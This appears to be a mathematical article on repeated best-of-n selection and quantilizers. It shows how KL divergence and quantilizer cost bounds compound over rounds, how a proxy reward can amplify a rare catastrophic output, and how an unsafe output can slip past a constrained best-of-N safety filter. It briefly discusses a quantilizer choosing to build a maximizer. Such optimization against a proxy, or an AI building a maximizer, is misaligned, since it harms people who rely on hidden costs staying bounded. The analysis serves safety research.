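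Several small rounds can also be more accurate than one large selection when the scorer makes fresh errors each round. Suppose the scorer labels each output good or bad, gets a quarter of the labels wrong at random, and picks at random among the outputs labelled good, or among all of them if none is. Given one good and one bad output, it picks the good one 75 per cent of the time, so three rounds of best-of-2 produce a good output with probability 0.838, as in the table. A single best-of-8 gives 0.748, because it labels each candidate once, while each extra round checks the surviving outputs again.

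That advantage disappears when the errors repeat. A fixed reward model's errors normally do, because it computes the same score each time it receives the same text. The identity then holds exactly for the proxy reward's ranking, including where that ranking is wrong. On the quarter of prompts that the third scorer gets wrong, the better output's probability falls to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.004 after one, two and three rounds. The average across all prompts can't exceed 0.75, however many rounds the developer runs. After one round, fresh and repeated errors both give an average of 0.625, so a developer can't tell from that figure alone which kind the scorer makes.

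A rare mistake can stay hidden for much longer. Suppose a faulty output has a base probability of one in a million, but the reward model ranks it first. Under exact distillation with best-of-2, its probability roughly doubles each round while it remains small. It reaches 0.1 per cent after 10 rounds, 3 per cent after 15, 65 per cent after 20 and 98 per cent after 22. Goldberg and Deb calculate that the best member of a population of M takes about log₂ M + log₂(ln M) generations to displace all but one of the others, or just under 24 generations for M = 1,000,000.

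Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which compares each candidate with several opponents and selects the candidate with the highest average win rate. The league can tolerate repeated errors on particular pairs, but it can still select an incorrect solution if that solution has an unusually high average win rate.

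## Does the KL divergence add up over rounds?

For best-of-n with a fixed ranking, the final model's KL divergence from the base model is larger than the sum of the per-round divergences, each measured from the previous round's model, and the gap widens with every round. After ten rounds of best-of-2, the per-round divergences sum to 1.93, but the final model's divergence from the base model is 5.93.

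Both figures follow from the single-round formula. One round moves the model ln n − 1 + 1/n away from its predecessor, so the k steps sum to k·(ln n − 1 + 1/n). Since k rounds equal one best-of-n^k, the distance from the base model is the same formula with n^k in place of n:

Total KL = k·ln n − 1 + n^(−k)

Total − sum = (k − 1) − k/n + n^(−k)

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Sum of the steps | Total from the base model | Gap |
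|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.636 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 1.204 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 2.497 | 1.531 |
| 10 | 1.931 | 5.932 | 4.001 |

These figures are for a model with very many improbable outputs, but the gap also appears in small models. In the four-output model, two rounds of best-of-2 have KL divergences of 0.174 and 0.173, each measured from the model before that round. These sum to 0.347, while the total divergence from the original model is 0.590. With so few outputs, the total soon levels off over further rounds.

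### Where the gap comes from

The density ratio between the final model and the base model is a product of k ratios, one for each round, so its logarithm is a sum of k logarithms. The total KL divergence averages each of these logarithms over the final model's outputs. A round's own KL divergence instead averages that round's logarithm over the outputs of the model the round produced, so the rounds' KL divergences need not add up to the total.

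Later rounds shift outputs towards high quantiles, where the earlier rounds had their largest density ratios. For example, the first round of best-of-2 has a density ratio of 2u at quantile u. Immediately after that round, the average quantile is 2/3, and the average logarithm of the ratio is 0.193. After nine more rounds, the average quantile is about 0.999, where the first round's ratio is almost 2, and the average logarithm of that same ratio over the new outputs is 0.692.

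The exact contribution of each round takes two steps to derive. Round i turns a best-of-n^(i−1) model into a best-of-n^i model, so at base quantile u its density ratio is

n^i·u^(n^i − 1) / [n^(i−1)·u^(n^(i−1) − 1)] = n·u^(n^i − n^(i−1)).

The average of ln u over best-of-N outputs is −1/N, and the final model has N = n^k. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over the final model gives

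contribution of round i = ln n − (n^i − n^(i−1))/n^k.

For three rounds of best-of-4, n^k is 64 and the contributions are as follows.

| Round | Contribution to the total | Value | The round's own KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 4 − 3/64 | 1.339 | 0.636 |
| 2 | ln 4 − 12/64 | 1.199 | 0.636 |
| 3 | ln 4 − 48/64 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| All | ln 64 − 63/64 | 3.174 | 1.909 |

Only the last round contributes exactly its own KL divergence. Every earlier round contributes more, and the first contributes nearly the full ln 4.

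A developer tracking the total KL divergence from the base model during training would see it grow by more each round. Round k adds ln n − (n − 1)/n^k. With best-of-2, the first round adds 0.193, the second 0.443 and the third 0.568, and later rounds add close to ln 2, or 0.693. A late round therefore adds about 3.6 times the KL divergence between consecutive models.

### Other loops that reuse one score

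The gap also appears outside best-of-n. Many training methods maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The exact solution multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each round's solution becomes the reference for the next, K exact rounds equal a single round from the original model with β divided by K. This parallels the n^k identity, except that the effects of the rounds accumulate in the exponent.

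The gap then has a direct interpretation. In one round, the logarithm of the density ratio is r/β minus a constant. Averaging it over the final model instead of the model just after that round changes the result by

(expected reward under the final model − expected reward just after the round)/β.

Each round's extra contribution is the increase in expected reward over later rounds, divided by β. Shu and colleagues show that expected reward never falls along this path, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the reward. The total KL divergence is therefore never less than the sum of the per-round divergences.

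How far the total KL divergence exceeds the sum of the per-round divergences depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with variance σ² under the base model. Each round raises the average reward by σ²/β, leaves the variance unchanged and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). After K rounds the average has risen by Kσ²/β, and the total KL divergence is K²·σ²/(2β²), which is K times the sum. With a pass-or-fail reward, by contrast, the total can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the base model's pass rate.

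*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) contains a related inequality for iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that trains on preferences between outputs and here uses the previous round's model as the reference. Rearranged, the inequality is

KL(optimal ‖ round j) ≥ KL(optimal ‖ round j + 1) + KL(round j + 1 ‖ round j),

where the model before the bars supplies the outputs for the average. Applying it round after round shows that the steps can never sum to more than the KL divergence of the optimal model from the base model. If the optimal model always returns one output with base probability ε, that ceiling is ln(1/ε). The sum of the steps can therefore stay modest, however many rounds a developer runs, while the model travels all the way to the optimum. The slack in the inequality is again a difference in expected reward divided by β.

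Loops with a fixed score can still differ greatly in speed. Best-of-n ranks the current model's outputs afresh each round, so its pressure grows when measured in base quantiles. For comparison, consider a loop with β = 1 and a fixed reward of ln u, where u is always the base quantile. Its first round multiplies the base probabilities by a factor proportional to u, which matches best-of-2. Ten rounds multiply them by a factor proportional to u^10, which matches best-of-11, whereas ten rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-1,024. Even in this much slower loop, the KL divergences of the ten steps sum to only 0.378, while the total divergence from the base is 1.489.

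### Many small steps

The gap matters most to a developer who limits how far each round may move from the previous model and assumes that the limits add up. Sessa and colleagues include an optional penalty of this type in J-BOND. The penalty applies to the divergence from the moving anchor rather than from the base model, so it slows movement in each round but doesn't limit the total.

A small enough limit rules out even best-of-2, so the calculation needs values of n between 1 and 2. The density n·u^(n−1) is valid for any real n ≥ 1. Beirami and colleagues point out that distillation methods already use this extension, although it may not be obvious how to sample from it. If the quantiles are known, one way to sample is to accept a draw at quantile u with probability u^(n−1) and otherwise draw again, which takes n draws on average. The multiplication rule still holds, because raising the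 cumulative distribution to the power n also works for fractional n.

Suppose each round is limited to a KL divergence of 0.01. Solving ln n − 1 + 1/n = 0.01 gives n ≈ 1.156, a very mild preference for better outputs. Over a hundred such rounds, the per-round divergences sum to 1.0, but the total KL divergence from the starting model is about 13.5. The hundred rounds are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n with n of about 2 million, which is also the largest density ratio.

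Smaller steps make the problem worse if the developer keeps the same summed budget. In every row of the next table, the steps sum to 1.0.

| Limit per round | Rounds | n per round | Total KL | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.62 | 3.8 | 125 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.156 | 13.5 | 2 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.046 | 44.1 | 4 × 10^19 |

This happens because the KL divergence of a small step is approximately (ln n)²/2. Reducing the per-round limit by a factor of 100 reduces ln n by only about a factor of 10, but allows 100 times as many rounds within the same budget. The logarithm of the equivalent n is the number of rounds times ln n, so it becomes about ten times larger. To keep the total KL divergence to 1.0 over 100 rounds, the developer would need a per-round limit of about 0.00017, which is about 60 times stricter than 0.01.

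Because of the square, small steps add like lengths whose squares are the KL divergences. Two equal steps in the same direction double the length and quadruple the KL divergence. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, prove a worst-case version of this for normal distributions in any number of dimensions. If two small steps have KL divergences ε₁ and ε₂, the total is at most approximately

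ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

Two steps with a KL divergence of 0.01 each can therefore total up to 0.0428, and two steps of 1 can total up to 8.14. The worst case occurs when all three distributions share a mean and both steps stretch the distribution along the same axis. Best-of-n distributions aren't normal, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they come close to its bound when the steps are small. Two best-of-n rounds of 0.01 total 0.038, while two rounds of 1 total only 2.71.

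The result matters for safety arguments that proceed one step at a time. Xiao and colleagues describe earlier work in safe reinforcement learning that extended a single-step guarantee to several steps using a looser inequality, under which two steps of ε could total about 8ε. The bound from Xiao and colleagues halves that to 4ε, which is still twice the 2ε that simple addition would give.

For arbitrary distributions, the total KL divergence can exceed any fixed multiple of the sum over rounds. For example, a base model might give a particular 100-token answer a probability of 10^−30. One round of faulty training raises it to 1 in 10,000, and the next raises it to 1 in 100, with the probabilities of all other outputs shrinking in proportion. The two rounds have KL divergences of 0.006 and 0.036, which sum to 0.042, but the total divergence from the base model is 0.63, or 15 times as much.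 A smaller base probability would make the multiple larger. Exact best-of-n can't raise a probability this much in two rounds, because it multiplies each output's probability by at most n per round.

The simplest fix is to measure the KL divergence from the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method of estimating it, which is to sample from the model in training and compute the probabilities of those samples under a reference model. If the reference is the base model, the average difference between the trained model's log-probabilities and the base model's estimates the total divergence, including the effects of every round. The developer has to keep the base model and run it on the samples. If the reference is the previous round's model, the estimate covers only the latest round.

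### Which measures add exactly

A quantilizer's KL divergence does add up. Suppose each round keeps the top fraction q of the current model, and distillation is exact. Two rounds keep the top q² of the base model and k rounds keep the top q^k, provided that the ranking stays fixed. If no cut splits an output, the total KL divergence is

ln(1/q^k) = k·ln(1/q),

which is exactly the sum of the steps. Three rounds with q = 1/2 have steps of 0.693 and a total of 2.079. Because all the survivors of a round share one density ratio, later rounds can move probability around among them without changing the average of its logarithm.

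For best-of-n, the max-divergence adds up exactly over rounds. The largest density ratio is n in every round and always occurs at the top quantile, so the max-divergence after k rounds is k·ln n. The total is lower if there are finitely many outputs.

Unlike the total KL divergence, the total max-divergence can never exceed the sum of the steps, for any sequence of models, even when the criterion changes or training is faulty. This is because an output's overall density ratio is the product of its ratios in the separate rounds, and none of those exceeds the largest ratio of its round. If the max-divergence is limited to 0.01 per round, best-of-n can use n = 1.01. After 100 rounds, the largest density ratio is then at most e, or about 2.72, and best-of-n with a fixed ranking reaches a total KL divergence of only 0.37.

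The max-divergence is hard to estimate from samples, because the output with the largest probability ratio may never appear in them. If distillation is exact, a developer can calculate the max-divergence from n and k, but the result doesn't apply to the real model when training is imperfect.

Mroueh gives formulas for several other measures of a single best-of-n selection. Replacing n with n^k in each formula gives the total after k rounds, so the measures can be compared for ten rounds of best-of-2 in the continuous case.

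| Measure | One round | Sum of ten rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the base model's outputs | 0.307 | 3.07 | 1,016 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the current model's outputs | 0.193 | 1.93 | 5.93 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.288 | 2.88 | 6.24 |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 0.504 | 5.04 | 6.68 |
| Max-divergence | 0.693 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Total variation | 0.250 | 2.50 | 0.99 |

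The gap shrinks as the Rényi order rises and closes at the max-divergence, because higher orders give more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of outputs. It never exceeds 1, so adding it up over rounds overstates the movement rather than understating it.

The first row reverses the roles of the two models, so one round gives n − 1 − ln n. The total is so large because the average includes the base model's poor and middling outputs, which ten rounds have made extremely rare. For example, the density ratio at the base model's median output is 1,024 × 0.5^1,023 after ten rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the direction averaged over the new model the most common KL penalty, but notes that the other direction is closer to an objective used for distillation.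 Developers who report a KL divergence over several rounds therefore need to say which direction they used.

Dividing these quantities by ln 2 converts them to bits. Picking one candidate out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no choices, so best-of-1,024 selection uses ten bits and each round of best-of-2 uses one. The max-divergence equals these counts exactly. The total KL divergence is 8.6 bits, but the KL divergences of the individual rounds add up to only 2.8 bits. For a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024, the KL divergence and the max-divergence are both ten bits.

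### When the criterion changes

All the best-of-n totals so far assume that every round ranks outputs the same way, but a developer may retrain the reward model between rounds or select for a different quality. With two rounds of best-of-2, the second round always contributes its own KL divergence, ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193. The first round contributes ln 2 plus the average of ln u over the final model's outputs, where u is the base quantile under the first criterion. Changing the criterion for the second round therefore affects the total only through this average.

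If the second criterion is the same as the first, the final model is a best-of-4. The average of ln u is then −1/4, so the first round contributes 0.693 − 0.250 = 0.443. The second round contributes 0.193, for a total of 0.636.

If the criteria are independent, an output's rank on the first gives no information about its rank on the second. The first round has density ratio 2u and leaves v, the base quantile under the second criterion, uniformly distributed. The second round has density ratio 2v and does not change the distribution of u. The average of ln u therefore remains −1/2, so the first round still contributes 0.193, and the total is 0.386, the sum of the two rounds' separate KL divergences.

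If the criteria are opposite, the second round keeps the output that the first criterion ranks lower. After the first round, an output lies above quantile u with probability 1 − u². Both candidates in the second round must lie above u for the kept one to do so, which has probability (1 − u²)². The final density ratio is therefore 4u(1 − u²). With w = u², the density of w is 2(1 − w), and the average of ln u is

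½ · ∫₀¹ 2(1 − w)·ln w dw = −1 + 1/4 = −3/4.

The first round contributes 0.693 − 0.750 = −0.057, and the total is 0.136.

| Second criterion | Average of ln u | First round | Second round | Total KL | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | −1/4 | 0.443 | 0.193 | 0.636 | 4 |
| Independent | −1/2 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.386 | 4 |
| Opposite | −3/4 | −0.057 | 0.193 | 0.136 | 1.54 |

For continuous scores, every other pair of criteria gives a total between 0.136 and 0.636. The second round always assigns its candidates the same set of weights, from 0 to 2, and the criterion determines only which outputs get the high weights. The average of ln u is highest when the high weights go to outputs with high u and lowest when they go to outputs with low u. A retrained reward model that still ranks most pairs of outputs the same way as its predecessor should give a total nearer the upper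 end.

When the steps are small, these cases are like movements in space. Repeating a criterion continues in a straight line, an independent criterion turns at a right angle, and an opposite one reverses direction. With steps as large as best-of-2, selecting by a criterion and then by its opposite doesn't return the model to its starting point. The average base quantile is then 8/15 instead of 1/2, and outputs at both extremes are less common than they were at the start.

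The cancellation also doesn't last if the developer keeps alternating. One round of best-of-2 followed by one of worst-of-2 turns a cumulative share F into 1 − (1 − F²)². A share of about 0.618 does not change, while smaller shares shrink towards 0 and larger ones grow towards 1, so the model gradually concentrates on outputs near the 62nd percentile of the base model. In the long run, each pair of rounds adds about 0.42 to the total KL divergence, slightly more than the sum of the divergences for its two steps, which is 0.386.

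When each round selects on an independent criterion, the total KL divergence equals the sum of the rounds' divergences for any number of rounds, but the largest density ratio is as high as when every round uses the same criterion. After ten rounds of best-of-2 on ten independent criteria, the total KL divergence is 1.93, compared with 5.93 for ten rounds on the same criterion. An output at the top of all ten rankings is still 1,024 times as likely as under the base model.

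## How does the quantilizer cost bound weaken with each round?

If distillation is exact, each round multiplies the cost bound by 1/q for a q-quantilizer and by n for best-of-n. After k rounds, the expected cost can be as high as q^(−k) or n^k times the base model's. With q = 0.1, that limit is ten times the base model's expected cost after one round and a thousand times after three. The expected cost gets close to the limit if the harm lies at the very top of the proxy ranking, and doesn't grow if the harm is unrelated to the ranking.

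### Taylor's bound and its proof

Let r be an output's density ratio and c its cost. Multiplying an output's base probability by r gives its current probability, so the current model's expected cost is the base model's average of r·c. If no density ratio exceeds M, then

current expected cost = base average of r·c ≤ M × base expected cost.

This step needs non-negative costs, because replacing r with a larger number would make a negative term smaller.

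For a q-quantilizer, M is 1/q. Outputs above the cut have a ratio of exactly 1/q, and Carey checks the only case that isn't obvious, an output that the cut splits. The split output and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so multiplying each of their base probabilities by 1/q would give a total of at least 1. The split output gets only the probability that remains after the outputs above it get theirs, so its ratio can't exceed 1/q.

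The worst-case multiple on expected cost is the largest density ratio between the model and the base model, whatever method produced the model. If the output with the largest ratio has a cost of 1 and every other output has a cost of 0, the expected cost is multiplied by exactly that ratio, so no smaller multiple works for every cost function. The multiple has no limit if the model can return an output that has zero probability under the base model. Carey notes that this affects methods that pick the one action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to demonstrations, because any single action has a base probability of zero when there is a continuum of actions.

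Taylor's optimality theorem follows from the same limit. A rule that guarantees at most 1/q times the base cost, for every non-negative cost function, can give no output more than 1/q times its base probability. If such a rule leaves a high-scoring output below its limit while giving some probability to a lower-scoring one, moving probability from the lower to the higher raises the expected score and keeps the guarantee. Once no such move remains, the top outputs are all at their limits and the rest have zero probability, which is the definition of a q-quantilizer.

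### Compounding over rounds

Running k rounds of an exact q-quantilizer with the same criterion is equivalent to running one q^k-quantilizer, so Taylor's bound after k rounds is q^(−k) times the base cost. By Taylor's optimality theorem, no other rule with the same cost bound has a higher expected proxy reward. For k rounds of best-of-n, the bound is n^k times the base cost. A developer who accepts a bound of 1,000 times the base cost can run three rounds of best-of-10 or nine of best-of-2.

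The bound can also help decide when to stop. Suppose the proxy reward measures a real benefit and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model, whose expected hidden cost is 0.0001 in the same units. After k rounds with q = 0.1, the average reward is 1 − 0.1^k/2 and the expected cost is at most 0.0001 × 10^k.

| Rounds | Average reward | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed net value |
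|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 0.1 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.000 |

Each round closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap to the top reward but multiplies the cost bound by ten. In this example, two rounds give the best guarantee, and four give a worse guarantee than none. The best number of rounds depends on the reward distribution. But as long as the base model has some hidden cost and a finite average reward, the guaranteed value eventually falls without limit as the rounds continue.

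The n^k limit still holds if the selection criterion changes between rounds, because the rounds' density ratios multiply and none exceeds n. A best-of-n winner belongs to a given harmful set only if at least one of the n draws does, and the probability of that is at most n times the set's current probability. This is true however the scorer picks the winner, so even with a noisy, inconsistent or malicious scorer, k rounds can't raise the expected cost by more than a factor of n^k.

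Changing the criterion between rounds can lower the largest density ratio for best-of-n, but it doesn't change a quantilizer's cost bound. Two rounds of best-of-2 on opposite criteria have a largest density ratio of only 1.54, because the second round partly undoes the first. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 that keeps the top half and then the bottom half of the survivors ends up with the outputs between the 50th and 75th percentiles, each four times as likely as under the base model. Whatever the criteria, k quantilizer rounds leave a set with a base probability of q^k, so the cost bound is always q^(−k). In this example, the average quantile on the first criterion is 0.625, compared with 0.875 after two rounds on that criterion alone, yet the bound is fourfold in both cases.

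### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

The earlier example of a top-ranked output with a base probability of one in a million shows how close the cost can come to the limit if that output is catastrophic. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies the output's probability by exactly ten each round until it reaches 1. After k rounds of best-of-10, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(10^k).

| Rounds | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 | Best-of-10 samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
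|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 3 million |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.632 | 3 |

The quantilizer reaches its limit in every round, and best-of-10 stays within 5 per cent of the same limit for five rounds. Taylor's bound therefore can't be improved without some knowledge of the cost. The last column supports using small rounds with testing in between. A developer who can recognise the catastrophe and examines 3,000 outputs after each round would probably find it after the third, when it is still rare. A single best-of-1,000,000 selection would give no such warning.

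A safety filter may not help either. Constrained best-of-N discards candidates whose learned safety score is below a threshold b, then returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward. A proof in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a model with one safe output and one unsafe output of probability ε. The unsafe output should have a safety score of 0, but the filter gives it exactly b, so it passes. It also has the higher proxy reward, so it is returned whenever it appears among the N candidates. The filter's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is b·√ε, which is only b/1,000 when ε is one in a million. Even with an error this small, the procedure almost always returns the unsafe output when N is large enough.

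The unsafe output doesn't have to rank first. Consider any score threshold, and let a be the base probability of a safe output scoring above it and d the base probability of an unsafe one that passes the filter and scores above it. If the N draws include such an unsafe output and no safe one above the threshold, the winner is unsafe. This gives a lower bound on the probability of an unsafe winner:

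(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − d)^N.

With a = 10^(−8), d = 10^(−6) and N = 10^7, the bound is 0.905. Some safe outputs may score higher than every unsafe one but be too rare to appear.

### Harm elsewhere in the ranking

If a catastrophic output scores slightly below the best outputs, its probability rises and then falls over repeated rounds. Suppose the base model has very many outputs and the catastrophic one is at the 99.95th percentile. Best-of-10 makes it 10 times as likely as under the base model after one round, 95 times after two and 607 times after three. The ratio then drops to 67 after the fourth round and almost to zero after the fifth, because better-scoring outputs take up almost all the probability. The quantilizer makes the same output 1,000 times as likely after three rounds and excludes it in the fourth. More selection can therefore remove a harm that earlier rounds made more likely,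 but a developer who doesn't know where the harm ranks can't rely on this.

For costs spread over many outputs, only the average cost at each quantile matters. Let m(u) be the average cost of base-model outputs at quantile u. After k rounds of best-of-n, with N = n^k, the expected cost is

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·m(u) du.

If the cost is unrelated to the proxy reward, m(u) is constant and comes out of the integral. The remaining integral is the total probability, which is 1, so the expected cost never changes. Suppose the reward model scores how clearly an answer is written, and clear answers are just as likely to contain a dangerous error as unclear ones. Selecting for clarity then has no effect on the rate of dangerous errors.

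The expected cost also stays well below the bound when cost is only mildly related to rank. If the average cost rises in a straight line from zero at the bottom of the ranking to twice the base average at the top, the expected cost is 2N/(N + 1) times the base cost. This multiplier is 1.82 after one round of best-of-10 and never reaches 2. More generally, if m(u) is continuous at the top of the ranking, the expected cost approaches the average cost there as the rounds continue. The expected cost grows large only if harm is much more common among the highest-scoring outputs than among the merely good ones.

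### What knowledge of the cost's tail adds

Taylor's bound uses only the average cost. A developer who also knows how quickly very high costs become rare under the base model can replace n^k with a factor that grows more slowly.

The mildest such assumption is that the average squared cost is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of r·c is at most the square root of the average r² times the square root of the average c². By the order-2 Rényi formula given earlier, the average of r² for best-of-N is at most N²/(2N − 1), so

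expected cost after k rounds ≤ N/√(2N − 1) × root-mean-square base cost, where N = n^k.

When N is large, the multiplier is close to √(N/2), and each round raises it by a factor of about √n instead of n. For a quantilizer, the multiplier is q^(−k/2), which grows by a factor of exactly √(1/q) per round.

The new bound can be weaker than Taylor's because the root-mean-square cost can be far above the average. The one-in-a-million catastrophe, with a cost of 1, has a root-mean-square cost of 0.001. After three rounds of best-of-10, the new bound is 0.022, much weaker than Taylor's 0.001. After six rounds, the new bound is 0.707, Taylor's is 1, and the true value is 0.632.

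Stronger bounds are available for costs with thinner tails. A cost is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ, the base average of exp(λ × (cost − mean)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Roughly, its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mroueh proves that a reward with this property can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), where KL is the divergence from the base model. Nothing in the proof depends on the quantity being a reward, so the result also covers costs. A standard inequality for the KL divergence gives, for every positive λ,

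λ × (rise in expected cost) ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2·KL)/σ gives the result. For k rounds of best-of-n, KL is at most k·ln n − 1 + n^(−k), so the possible rise grows roughly as √k.

With best-of-10, the cost can rise by at most 1.68σ after one round, 3.44σ after three and 5.06σ after six. If the cost is normally distributed and the proxy reward ranks outputs exactly by cost, the true rises are 1.54σ, 3.24σ and 4.86σ, so the bound is nearly tight. These bounds use the total KL divergence between the original and final models. Using the sum of the six per-round divergences instead gives 4.10σ, which is not a valid bound because the true rise is larger.

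A cost with a somewhat heavier tail may be sub-gamma. Mroueh's bound on the rise is then σ√(2·KL) + s·KL, where s is a scale parameter, and the s·KL term makes it grow roughly in proportion to k. The next table applies the bounds to an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1, for which σ and s are both 1. The last column gives the expected cost when the proxy reward ranks outputs exactly by cost, which is the worst case for this distribution.

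| Rounds of best-of-10 | Taylor's bound | Root-mean-square bound | Sub-gamma bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 18.9 | 14.4 |

After six rounds, knowing the shape of the cost distribution's tail reduces the guaranteed limit from a million times the base cost to about 19 times. But the shape is hard to estimate from samples. If one output in a million has a cost of a million and the rest cost nothing, the average cost is 1 and the root-mean-square cost is 1,000. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99 per cent chance of containing no costly output, in which case the developer would estimate both figures as zero. Tail-based bounds suit costs that have a known maximum or vary moderately between outputs, such as excess length, but they offer little protection against rare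 disasters. A harm that either happens, with a cost of 1, or doesn't is always sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2. If its probability is one in a million, this σ gives a limit of about 0.84 after one round of best-of-10, when the true probability is 0.00001.

### Objections to the assumptions

Carey questions whether the unmeasured part of what people want is always a cost. He treats true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. Let −L be the lowest average hidden reward that the base distribution might have. If no output has a hidden reward above B, a q-quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least

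−L/q − (1/q − 1)·B.

With B = 0, this is Taylor's bound. With B = 1 and L = 0, the base distribution does no net harm, but for q = 0.1 the guaranteed level is −9 after one round and −99 after two. The guarantee has to allow for the quantilizer losing benefits that ordinary behaviour provided, as well as causing new harm.

Carey shows that when the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either the maximizer or the unmodified base distribution has a guarantee at least as good as a quantilizer's. A developer relying on guarantees alone would then select as hard as possible or not at all, rather than run a moderate number of rounds. When the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only the base distribution has a guarantee.

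The tail-based bounds partly address Carey's negative result, because the Cauchy–Schwarz and sub-Gaussian arguments also work for quantities that can be negative. A hidden reward with no upper or lower limit therefore still has a guarantee if its variance is known or its tail is thin. Carey's result allows for arbitrarily bad tails, which may be too pessimistic for a model that answers routine questions but is harder to dismiss for a system whose actions have large and lasting effects.

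A base distribution whose average value looks harmless can also have a large expected cost. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose half of the base model's outputs do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm. If the proxy reward doesn't distinguish between them, the average is zero before and after selection. But if the harmful outputs score higher, one round with q = 0.1 can leave only harmful outputs, and the average falls to −100. The cost bound still holds but gives no protection, because it allows ten times the base model's expected cost of 50, or 500, and no output does more than 100 units of harm.

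Other failures come from where the cut is placed. A cut that is too loose keeps mostly mediocre outputs, while one that is too tight may keep only outputs that score well by exploiting the proxy reward. Each round tightens the cut, so a developer can stop partway, but choosing when to stop requires some measure of the hidden cost. If a high proxy reward always comes with a high cost, no cut works, and the problem is the reward model.

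One alternative is to keep every output that scores within some percentage of the maximum. This excludes mediocre outputs but gives up the cost bound. If only one base output in a billion scores that well, each output kept becomes a billion times as likely as before. Capping the proxy reward at a level that many ordinary outputs reach is safer. As with pass-or-fail scores, random tie-breaking then limits the expected cost to 1/p times its base value, where p is the fraction of base outputs that reach the cap. With p = 1 per cent, the one-in-a-million catastrophe can't exceed a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the developer gives up any improvement above the cap.

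MIRI also considers the objection that a system looking for a good enough plan might choose to build a maximizer, because maximizers get good results. Its reply is that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution rarely produces such plans. This reply weakens with every round. If the base distribution includes such a plan once in a million outputs, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100,000. After six exact rounds, the bound no longer rules out choosing it every time.

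GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey's experiments show one practical difficulty. He had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1 per cent was about four games. A network that learns from so few examples may not play like the ideal quantilizer, which could be one reason the method did somewhat worse than imitation on that task. Best-of-n distillation can generate as many new outputs as the developer can afford, but it needs a model that already behaves acceptably.

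### Rounds of training and series of decisions

The factor 1/q can also multiply many times in repeated games, where one quantilizer makes a long series of decisions. However, an assumption that solves the problem in those games doesn't help with repeated distillation.

Suppose a system makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the base distribution picks each answer with probability 1/2. Each sequence of answers then has a base probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 applied to each decision separately can produce one chosen sequence every time. If only that sequence causes harm, the expected cost is about a million times higher than under the base distribution. Twenty rounds of distillation with q = 1/2 could raise it by the same factor. Quantilizing over whole sequences with q = 1/2 would limit the increase to a factor of 2.

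If the cost of the series is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, the multiplier in the bound does not grow with the number of decisions. Each decision costs at most 1/q times its base cost, so the total is at most 1/q times the total base cost. With q = 1/2, the limit is twice the total base cost for either 20 decisions or 20 million.

The same idea extends to a system that moves between finitely many states, where each state has a fixed penalty and the cost is a weighted sum of the penalties over time. The worst-case multiple is then the largest ratio, across all states, between the weighted share of time the system spends in a state and the share it spends there under its reference behaviour. If a state takes up 1 per cent of the time under the reference behaviour and 20 per cent under the new one, its penalty counts 20 times as much. Adding more steps doesn't by itself make the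 multiple grow exponentially. A program can compute the best policy under this kind of cost in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

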